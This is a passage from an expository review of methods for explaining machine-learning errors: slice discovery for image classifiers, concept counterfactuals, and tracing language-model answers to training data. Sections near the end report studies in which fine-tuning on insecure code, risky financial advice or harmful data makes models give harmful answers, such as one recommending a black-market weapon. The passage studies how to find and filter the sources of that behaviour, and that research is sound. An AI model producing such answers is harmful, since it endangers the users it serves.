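| Diseased | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| Diseased and no tag | 250 | 250 | 100% |

A search through single properties would find nothing, because the model does equally well with and without a tag. The slice appears only when the search combines the tag with the correct label, so many methods search one class at a time.

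### From errors to a description

In this example the tag is already a column in a table, but real images usually come without such tags. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of collapsed lungs and chest drains. Its method has to identify the patients without a drain using only the images, which it does in three steps.

The first step represents each case as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For photographs Domino uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place a picture and a fitting caption close together. The second step sorts the cases into slices. It looks for the slices that make the data most probable, where slice j contributes

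P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

for a case with embedding z, correct label y and predicted label ŷ. Cases in one slice therefore tend to look alike and to share the same kind of error, and a larger γ gives the kind of error more weight. The third step describes each slice in words. Domino subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the slice and picks the phrase closest to the difference from a list of thousands.

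Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of data and model in which they knew the failing group. Some groups were rare, some lacked a spurious feature, and some had unreliable labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the right name for the group first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

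For groups that lacked a spurious feature, however, a much simpler method did better than Domino's second step. It sorts cases only by their correct and predicted labels. In the X-ray example this would work perfectly, because every diseased patient the model classifies as healthy is untagged. But the developers would get 250 X-rays with no description, and someone would have to notice that none of them has the tag.

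Data in tables are easier to describe. In *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, Eberlein, Cito and Grunske label each prediction as right or wrong, train a second model to tell the two apart, and keep the three columns that help it most. They then use small decision trees to turn those columns into rules. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict whether programmers' changes to the same software will conflict, which good models do with about 95% accuracy. The rules flagged changes that added more than 23 lines, as well as changes that had more than one commit and involved files others were editing at the same time. These rules covered 62% of the model's errors and took under two seconds to find, while an earlier method covered 44% and took 37 minutes.

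Only 34% of the flagged predictions were wrong, though. That is far above the usual error rate, so the rules are useful as a warning. But a programmer who asked why the model got one change wrong would learn only that the model makes more errors than usual on changes of that kind, not what distinguished this change from similar ones the model got right.

### Coherent groups and wrong descriptions

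A description needs checking on new cases, and Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) show how often it fails that check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and gave 15 computer science students groups of pictures in which it had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of errors. For each group, the students looked at 20 pictures and described where they thought the model did badly.

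Johnson and colleagues then collected other pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 51% were correct. The figures were 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

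Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods look for groups with many errors, so they may pick out the failures among pictures of broccoli on pizza and leave out the successes. The group then looks convincing even if the model handles broccoli on pizza as well as any other broccoli.

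People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students described each group. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three agreed on only 25% and all gave different descriptions for 30%. If three people can explain the same 20 errors in three different ways, one person's explanation of a single error deserves even less confidence.

### Starting from named concepts

Domino forms its groups first and describes them in words afterwards, so the descriptions may have little to do with how the model reached its outputs. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Developers can overwrite a concept and see how the label changes.

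CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that matter most to the model's errors. For each misclassified case and each concept i, it computes the expected change in the predicted labels if the concept were fixed:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's estimate that the concept is present, ŷ is its set of label probabilities, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest averages and groups the misclassified cases by their predicted values for these concepts. It favours groups that share both the true and the predicted values. It then describes each group by the concepts that most affect which group a case belongs to.

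Konforti and colleagues used four datasets in which the groups that models fail on are known. In the first, most landbirds are pictured on land and most waterbirds on water. The second contains faces labelled by sex, with blond men and women in heavy make-up as the difficult groups. The third has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and in the fourth the model has to add two handwritten digits. For each method, the table gives the share of the best-matching slice that belongs to the known group, both among the slice's ten most typical members and across the whole slice.

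| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.72, 0.17 | 0.22, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.70 |
| Faces | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.17 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.92, 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.70, 0.51 | 0.83, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| Digit sums | 0.44, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.95, 0.90 |

GEORGE clusters the network's activations within each class, while HiBug2 tags the images and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Domino's slices, the groups of examples it finds, often had a few typical members ranked at the top and a mixture of other cases below.

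The comparison favours CB-SLICE in one respect. Its list of concepts included the background of each bird picture and the colour of the digits, so the known cause was always among the candidates. A hospital that had never thought of tags would not have put "tag" on its list. It would also need a concept bottleneck model, and if its own model was an ordinary network, the analysis might explain a substitute. (Developers can build such a model on top of an existing network, which reduces this problem.)

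Scores for the same method also vary a lot between papers. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the bird pictures. The difference from Konforti and colleagues' score may come partly from the validation images, which Konforti and colleagues drew from the training data, where landbirds on water are scarce. Their setup is closer to the situation of a developer who has only biased data.

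Among landbirds that the model called waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a group in which the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size". In the data, about 94% of medium-sized birds were waterbirds, as were practically all medium-sized birds beside a lake. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so water alone was usually not enough to cause the error. An investigator who knew this dataset would still blame the water in the background, because the spurious link between water and waterbirds was real.

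In other slices, the model predicted the concepts correctly but still got the label wrong. Only about 1.5% of the men were blond without a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the last part of the model had been trained on too few such men. The errors on patients A and B would both be of this kind, since a model could correctly detect that the tag was missing and whether the sign was present, and still label them healthy.

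### Hypotheses written by a language model

Lists of tags describe relations poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "person" don't show that a person is partly hiding the bicycle, which may be why a detector missed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from whole sentences. Their method, GH-ESD, uses a language model to suggest conditions that are likely to make a task hard. It also uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to describe regions of sampled pictures, and turns recurring features into further hypotheses.

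The vision-language model then judges how well each hypothesis fits each object. The method compares the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as c rises. To test this, it sorts the objects by c, slides a window along the list, fits a straight line in each window, and requires the steepest slope to exceed a threshold. The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, but "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

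To test the method, GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues had experts define 42 groups of errors that object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, had made on about 12,000 pictures. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups. For detection, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD matched best to each group belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for FACTS, a clustering method that they adapted to the task. GH-ESD gave developers 102 slices to read, of which 74% were relevant to a known group, while HiBug2 gave them 3,666, of which 36% were relevant.

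Zhang and colleagues then used one of the slices to repair a detector. Ordinary further training on pictures of bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to pictures in which a person partly hid the bicycle raised it to 33.6. This is stronger evidence than a high error rate because it comes from changing the training. It doesn't establish whether the repaired detector would find any particular bicycle that the old one missed.

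In the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined groups, so all remaining errors belonged to a real pattern. This makes the benchmark a weaker guide to real audits, where models also make scattered errors that can look like a pattern by chance.

### Patterns that arise by chance

If developers test 41 descriptions unrelated to a model's errors, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%, assuming the descriptions are independent. With 3,666 such descriptions, they should expect about 183 false patterns.

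*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes an audit called JANUS that estimates how many patterns chance would produce. Before looking at the errors, the auditors fix a list of yes/no descriptions of the cases. For each description, JANUS computes the difference in error rate between the cases that fit and those that don't, then shuffles the yes and no answers among the cases and computes the difference again. A shuffled description, or decoy, has no real connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

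For L real descriptions and K decoys, the estimated share of false patterns at a threshold τ is

(L/K) · D(τ) / R(τ)

where R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real descriptions and decoys whose difference is at least τ. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. With 10 descriptions and 200 decoys, for example, a threshold that six real descriptions pass is acceptable if no more than 12 decoys pass it. The surviving descriptions then face a second check on cases that the auditors had set aside. The difference must point the same way and be at least ten percentage points.

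Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code by following links between tables. They deliberately made some questions hard by requiring a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of these wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six descriptions, five of which involved long chains and so amounted to one pattern.

It confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, a conventional search tool, did find a group of LongBench questions with an error rate of 93%, compared with about half for all the questions. But such a group may not hold up on other data. In a related analysis of LongBench, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half of the data, but only 5 points lower in the second. Tested alone,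 that description would have passed a significance test at the 1% level.

Repantis and colleagues tested the audit on data with shuffled errors, where every reported pattern is false, and on simulated data with one true pattern. They compared the audit with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when auditors test more descriptions.

| Set-up | Questions | Descriptions | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS finds a true 15-point difference |
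|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The false-report columns give the chance of reporting at least one false pattern after both checks. This chance was higher with JANUS than with the standard correction, and JANUS does not guarantee any particular rate. In a separate run on LongBench, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered the chance of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%. The last column may be a greater concern, because the audit needed a true difference of about 36 points in the first two set-ups and 46 in the third to have an 80% chance of detecting a pattern.

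The X-ray slice has a difference of more than 97 points, but it contains only 2.5% of the patients. A sample of 160 would include about four patients from the slice, too few for a reliable comparison. Repantis and colleagues excluded a description on MuSiQue because only nine questions did not fit it. A small audit could easily confirm no patterns even when the model is wrong on every untagged diseased patient.

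### From the group back to one output

A confirmed slice shows what kind of case the model gets wrong. Concept methods can test whether a named property affected the output in a single case, but they need a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the property.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, find the direction for each concept from examples. For "stripes", they take about 100 pictures with stripes and 100 without, record the activations in a late layer of the network, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the pictures with stripes, represents the concept. They test each boundary on further pictures and discard the concept if the boundary's accuracy is below 70%, which leaves 168 of 170 concepts.

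The effect of a concept on one output is then easy to measure. One takes the activations for the misclassified image, moves them along the concept's direction, and runs the rest of the network to see how the score changes. Abid and colleagues go further and look for the combination of concept changes that corrects the error. If b is the lower part of the network, t the upper part and cᵢ the direction for concept i, they choose amounts wᵢ that minimise

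ℓ(y, t(b(x) + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α · Σᵢ|wᵢ| + β · ‖w‖

The first term is the loss for the correct label y, so it falls as the network's score for that label rises. The other two terms penalise large changes and changes to many concepts, which keeps the explanation short. The method can't add a concept that is already in the image or remove one that isn't there, and it can't add more of a concept than the example images contained. Without these limits, its explanations sometimes added water to a picture of a dog already in water.

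In a test with planted biases, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each training set, one kind always appeared with the same cue, for example dogs with snow. They took 50 pictures that the network misclassified, all showing that animal without the cue. The cue was among the explanation's top three concepts for 95% of these errors. For networks trained without the planted link, the figure was 4% on the same pictures. The explanations therefore depended on what the network had learned, a dependence that many attribution maps fail to show for watermarks.

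The test provides less evidence about errors with other causes. These networks only had to reach 70% accuracy on held-back images, so they probably would have misclassified some of the 50 pictures even without the planted bias. The method still returned the planted cue for nearly all of the 50.

The medical examples raise the same doubt. Abid and colleagues took a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on frontal X-rays from one hospital and tested it on side views from another. For all 150 errors they examined, removing "lateral view" would have helped most. That is a sensible explanation of why the network does badly on side views, but some of those lungs may have been hard to diagnose from any angle, so the side view may not have caused every error.

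Another network was trained to recognise 114 skin conditions. Its training data included 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. "Dark skin" was among the top three concepts to remove for 23 of the 24 dark-skinned patients whose dermatitis the network missed. But the network was right only 20% of the time overall, so it may well have missed the condition in many light-skinned patients too.

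The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. When Abid and colleagues left the planted cue off the list, the method returned concepts that were related to the cue or often occurred with it. The concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' user tests had the same limit.

### A jay in a wetland

The photograph of a jay that a network called a little blue heron shows how much a concept score leaves open. Yamauchi and colleagues obtain their directions from text instead of example pictures. They fit a simple map from the network's activations z to the embeddings of CLIP, so that they can measure how well an image matches a phrase. The direction v for a phrase is the one in which this match improves fastest, and the phrase's influence on the score g for the predicted class is

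∇g(z)ᵀ · v

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v. For the jay, "wetland habitat" had an influence of 0.059 on the heron score. The phrases from two older methods had slightly negative influences, so they described changes that would make "heron" less likely.

Yamauchi and colleagues also tested the method on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. Among the top three phrases for each image, at most 2% lowered the score of the predicted class, compared with 25% to 50% for one of the older methods and 18% to 62% for the other, which was their own. The test is weak because the method chooses its phrases by the same influence that the test measures.

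A more basic problem is that the influence measures what would happen if the image looked more like a wetland, not how much the wetland already in the picture contributed. In most image classifiers the last layer is a weighted sum, so the gradient ∇g is the same for every photograph, and only v depends on the image. A jay on a garden fence might therefore also get a high influence for "wetland habitat". The candidate phrases come partly from a language model that receives only the name of the predicted class, and any list of phrases about herons is likely to mention wetlands.

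The training images make the explanation more plausible, since most of the herons are in wetlands. Such links are common in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs these networks were trained on. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) examined 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature that a network used for it, and people judged 630 of the features to be spurious. All 89 models they tested did worse on pictures where the usual spurious cues were weak. The drop tended to be largest for the same classes across models, which suggests that the data matter more than the training method.

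For some classes, the models did worse when the usual cue was present, because the cue was more strongly linked to another class. That could have happened with the jay. But Wang and colleagues found that many such pictures had the wrong label or contained several objects, so the first thing to check is whether the photograph also contains a heron.

The next check is to change the background. If the network labels the same bird "jay" in front of a forest, and labels other jays "heron" in front of a wetland, the background affects the output. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses a cruder version that doesn't require a new background. It adds noise to either the object or the spurious region and compares the drops in accuracy. For drakes, noise on any spurious region lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by less than 5.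 Wang and colleagues object that noisy regions look unlike anything in the training data, so a network might fail for that reason alone. A realistic new background would be better evidence.

Even a successful swap would show only that the network uses the background, not that the training pictures caused this error. To confirm that they did, researchers would have to retrain the network repeatedly with pictures of herons in varied settings. The errors on medium-sized landbirds are a reason to do this. Most landbirds on water were classified correctly, so something else about the misclassified ones also mattered.

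### Two patients in the same slice

Patients A and B belong to the same slice, the diseased patients without a tag. The model gets all of them wrong and all the tagged diseased patients right, so slice discovery correctly points to the tag. It would also suggest that the disease sign is irrelevant, because the model misses 5% of diseased patients both with the sign (225 of 4,500) and without it (25 of 500). But A and B differ only in the sign, and retraining would correct only A's error.

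Changing concepts until the output is correct doesn't distinguish the two patients either. A's X-ray already shows the sign, so the only permitted change that helps is adding a tag. For B, adding the sign raises the estimated chance of disease only to 32%, while adding a tag raises it to 68%. The shortest correction for both patients is therefore to add a tag. If a tag could be added gradually, A's output would become correct 13% of the way through and B's 87% of the way through, but this difference only reflects how confident the model was and doesn't show which error the biased data caused.

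Ignoring the tag's score does separate them, as it did with the feature scores, but only because the example model is a simple sum. With a real network, developers would have to retrain it.

They would not have to do so separately for each complaint. Once slice discovery has suggested the tag, the same retrained models can classify all 250 patients in the slice, showing which errors disappear and which, like B's, remain.

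## How can a language model's wrong answer be explained?

Developers can retrain an X-ray classifier as often as they need to, but hardly anyone can do that with a large language model. A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to respond like an assistant. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces the outputs of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, back to trillions of training tokens. Repeating pretraining on that scale to settle a complaint about one answer would cost far too much, so researchers usually repeat only fine-tuning, which leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining.

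Anyone can read OLMo's training text, which includes a collection called Dolma, but many developers keep theirs secret. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) also tests the models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of these models' training text overlaps with Dolma, so the paper tries Dolma's counts as a stand-in.

Language models also give longer answers than classifiers, which output a single label. A language model generates one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and all the tokens so far, so a wrong name in the first sentence may lead to a wrong date in the third. Anyone explaining the error therefore has to decide which token to explain. Most of the research avoids this problem by studying answers of a word or two.

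### A wrong year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller and a larger fine-tuned OLMo 2 model what year it was, using ten different wordings. Both models answered 2023 every time. 2023 was also the year that most often followed the word "In" in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers varied with the wording and did not consistently match the most frequent year in the pretraining text.

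Unlike in most such cases, van Adrichem and colleagues also retrained a model. When they fine-tuned the smaller model on ordinary data, it answered 2023 and gave that year an average probability of 47.5%. After fine-tuning on data without years, it answered 2021, with a probability of 19%. The frequent mentions of 2023 therefore explain why the model answered 2023 rather than 2021, but not why it failed to give the right year to someone asking in 2026. No training text can show when a user will ask, so that information has to come from the prompt. When the system prompt (the instructions that a developer places before the conversation) included a year, the model changed its answer to that year in 94.6% of 351 trials.

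The same model also implies a current year through its verb tenses. After "In 2015 there" it is more likely to continue with "was", and for later years with "is" or "will". The year at which it switches comes from pretraining and is hard to change. A date in the prompt moved the switch to the intended year only 1.7% of the time, and fine-tuning on data with shifted years succeeded in one of eight models. A model can therefore state that the year is 2030 and still use verbs that put 2028 in the future. An explanation of the stated year would be wrong for the verbs, although both concern the current year.

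### Errors from true sentences

Skewed frequencies in the training text can cause errors even if the text contains no false sentences. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea and got "Kim Jong Un". They think "North Korea" is so strongly linked to Kim that the word "singer" no longer affects the answer.

To test this idea, they trained models from scratch on artificial sentences. Some sentences shared most of their tokens but differed in one part, which determined the correct ending. One version appeared m times for every n appearances of the other, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They measured how often a model gave the common ending to the rare version, divided by how often it gave that ending to the common version, where it was correct. This relative error rate R followed

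R = α · log(P / P_c)

where P = m/n and α and P_c are constants. Moving from 2:1 to 10:1 thus adds as many errors as moving from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also increased with the size of the model and with the share of the sentence that both versions had in common.

Patient A's X-ray was ambiguous given the training data, so even an ideal learner would have called A healthy. An ideal learner would make no errors on these sentences, however, because the distinguishing part determines the answer. Better training might therefore help without any change to the data.

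A model can also answer wrongly because the information it needs was rare in its training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested models on medical abbreviations and found that accuracy rose with the number of times an abbreviation and its meaning occurred together in the training text (correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes but only 12 times alongside its meaning in the training dataset Dolma. A hospital could hardly guess from its own records that the abbreviation and its meaning so rarely appear together in a model's training text.

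### When the counts don't fit

A skew in the word counts of the training text may not be enough to explain a wrong answer. For the gender of people in different occupations, this explanation looked reasonable in 2024, when *How far can bias go?* found a strong correlation between the proportions in Dolma and those in the outputs of a pretrained OLMo model.

Fine-tuning can change a model's bias in ways that word counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 models write stories about a person with a given occupation and level of education. The first stage of fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.3, and after two further stages the odds were 3.1 times those of the pretrained model. In the data for the first stage, words for women outnumbered words for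 men by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a surplus to explain the change. For most of the 15 occupations they studied, that data mentioned men more often than women, so someone who had only those counts would have predicted a shift toward male characters.

Outsiders can't make even this check on a closed model. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. ChatGPT did the same in nearly 40,000 résumés it generated for the study. According to Walsh, it made women 1.6 years younger on average, gave them less work experience and rated older men as more qualified. Biased text and images online are a likely source, but nobody outside OpenAI can look up ChatGPT's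 training data, and the OLMo 3 result shows that a plausible source can turn out not to fit.

### Tracing an answer to documents

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training text for its words. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of an output that occur word for word in the training text, using an index that makes the search fast even in a very large collection. It then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

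Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. Each new name splits the matching passage into short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

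A second approach compares meanings by running the question and each training document through the model and ranking the documents by how similar the model's internal activations are. A third approach uses gradients, as the influence function does, to estimate how the answer would change if a document counted for more or less in training. Only the third approach is designed to measure a document's effect on the model.

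Earlier comparisons of plain word matching and gradient methods contradicted each other. Word matching did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. The benchmarks differed in text, questions and tasks all at once, so nobody could tell why the results disagreed.

### Changing one property of the text at a time

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that let them vary one property and keep the rest fixed. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so that it could have learned the answers only from their documents. In one task, a made-up function always returned the same made-up value. In another, arbitrary rules sorted objects into queues. A stalled vehicle, for example, might belong in the queue called "Birch". If N documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of those documents that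 it ranks in its top N.

The gradient methods did worse when more documents repeated each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the score of EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the influence function, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distracting documents that copied the format of the test question but described a different function. These lowered both scores, TRAK's to almost zero. The number of facts had much less effect. Word matching did well in all these tests because each invented function had a unique name, while comparing activations always did badly.

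The gradient methods failed because only a few tokens in a document state the fact, while the usual score averages over all of them. The loss function makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

The factor (1 − p) nearly eliminates the gradient from tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. A token with p = 0.99 keeps a hundredth of its gradient, and one with p = 0.5 keeps half. Once the model has learned a fact, it is likely to assign high probability to the tokens that state the fact, and even higher probability after fifty documents. This may partly explain why repetition did so much harm.

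Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table shows the results for the simplest gradient method, a plain product of two gradients, on the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points. One document about a sorting rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with the usual loss, which gave the most weight to the names of the objects. The document rose to 12th with the log-odds, which gave the most weight to the words that stated the outcome.

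They also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing dataset of real facts, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, switching to the log-odds increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30% to 46%. This is good evidence that the new scores identify documents that affect the model's accuracy, although keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test.

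The benchmark covers single-token answers, and when the sources are unknown, nobody can tell how many tokens to keep. A larger limitation for anyone investigating an error is that all these tests trace facts to documents that state them. A model can answer that Kim Jong Un is a singer even if no document states it. At best, tracing could return many true sentences about North Korea, and a reader would still have to notice that few of them mention singers.

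### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores correctly predict the effect of giving fine-tuning examples more or less weight. They mainly studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained the model separately after deleting those examples, counting them twice, or rewriting only their responses.

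Deleting and double-counting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights had no consistent effect either. Rewriting the responses to decline or to answer shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment on one model's refusals of harmful requests. Before any change, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test on which higher scores mean safer behaviour.

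| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples that should strengthen refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

If the selected examples had been the main cause of the refusals, deleting them should have weakened refusal more than deleting random ones, and counting them twice should have strengthened it, but neither happened. The last row shows that these examples are good places to teach the model something new, but their original text may have taught it very little. It may also have taught the same thing as thousands of other examples, so that deleting a few changes nothing, as with the five mislabelled cars. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test an example, but on its own is poor evidence that the example caused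 an answer.

The problem also affects methods other than influence functions. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase. Yet whichever method they used to rank the examples, removing the top 10% did not make the model use the phrase less. For most of the habits, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the habit no more than removing random ones. Fine-tuning only on programming problems brought out six of the seven habits, though some more weakly. It did not increase the seventh, refusing harmful requests.

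Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. This might also explain why OLMo 3's stories shifted towards women even though the counts did not, but nobody has tested that.

Refusal was also the exception in the removal tests, where removing the right examples did reduce it. These tests removed 10% or 25% of the data, compared with 2.5% in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The most effective methods for selecting examples were a simple classifier on the model's activations and a second language model that read the examples, rather than influence functions.

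Filtering also worked when the harmful data were narrow and separate. Training a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations made 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, and removing 6,000 chosen by EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2%. The language model that read the examples identified 97.3% of the risky advice, and removing the examples it picked out left no harmful answers.

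### From one sentence to a concept

Gradient methods usually start from one answer, much of which may be unrelated to the problem. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended a black-market weapon to a user who wanted revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. An ordinary influence function returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

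Their method replaces the answer with a concept. It first needs a direction v in the model's activations that stands for the concept, in this case "evil". The score of a training example z is then

I_v(z) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where f_v(x) measures how far the activations for a text x point in that direction. Apart from the sign convention, only the first term differs from the ordinary influence function, which has the gradient of the loss on the answer in its place. For the revenge question, the new scores led to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of these came from the harmful part of the training data.

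Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence scored highest lowered the ratings more than removing those that the ordinary influence function scored highest. Training only on the top-scoring examples raised the ratings. For insecure code, they were about ten times as high as after training on the whole dataset.

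A much faster version skips the gradients and scores each example by how far its activations point along v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the wrong maths solutions. The faster version did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on all of them, with an "evil" rating of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. Both evil ratings are very low, so the absolute gain is small.

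The main difficulty for an investigator is that someone must choose the concept first, as with the concept methods for images. The four datasets were also favourable cases, because half their examples were harmful in one particular way. When Rosser and Lee used a similar activation-based score on broad habits, it mostly did no better than chance.

### Does a model's own explanation predict its behaviour?

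One can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will produce fluent reasons. Researchers cannot check these against the model's true reasons, because nobody can read those from the weights. Instead, they test whether the explanation helps predict what the model does next.

Suppose a language model outputs that a patient has heart disease but gives a different answer for a second patient who differs only in age. An explanation of the first answer would have helped an observer anticipate the change if it mentioned age, but not if it mentioned only chest pain.

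Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. A model answers a question about a person and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and has to guess what the first model will answer about a similar person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

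(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has raised their accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The similar cases came from real datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and differed from the original in at most two features.

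The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models current around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. The explanations helped most on diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas about car accidents (6%).

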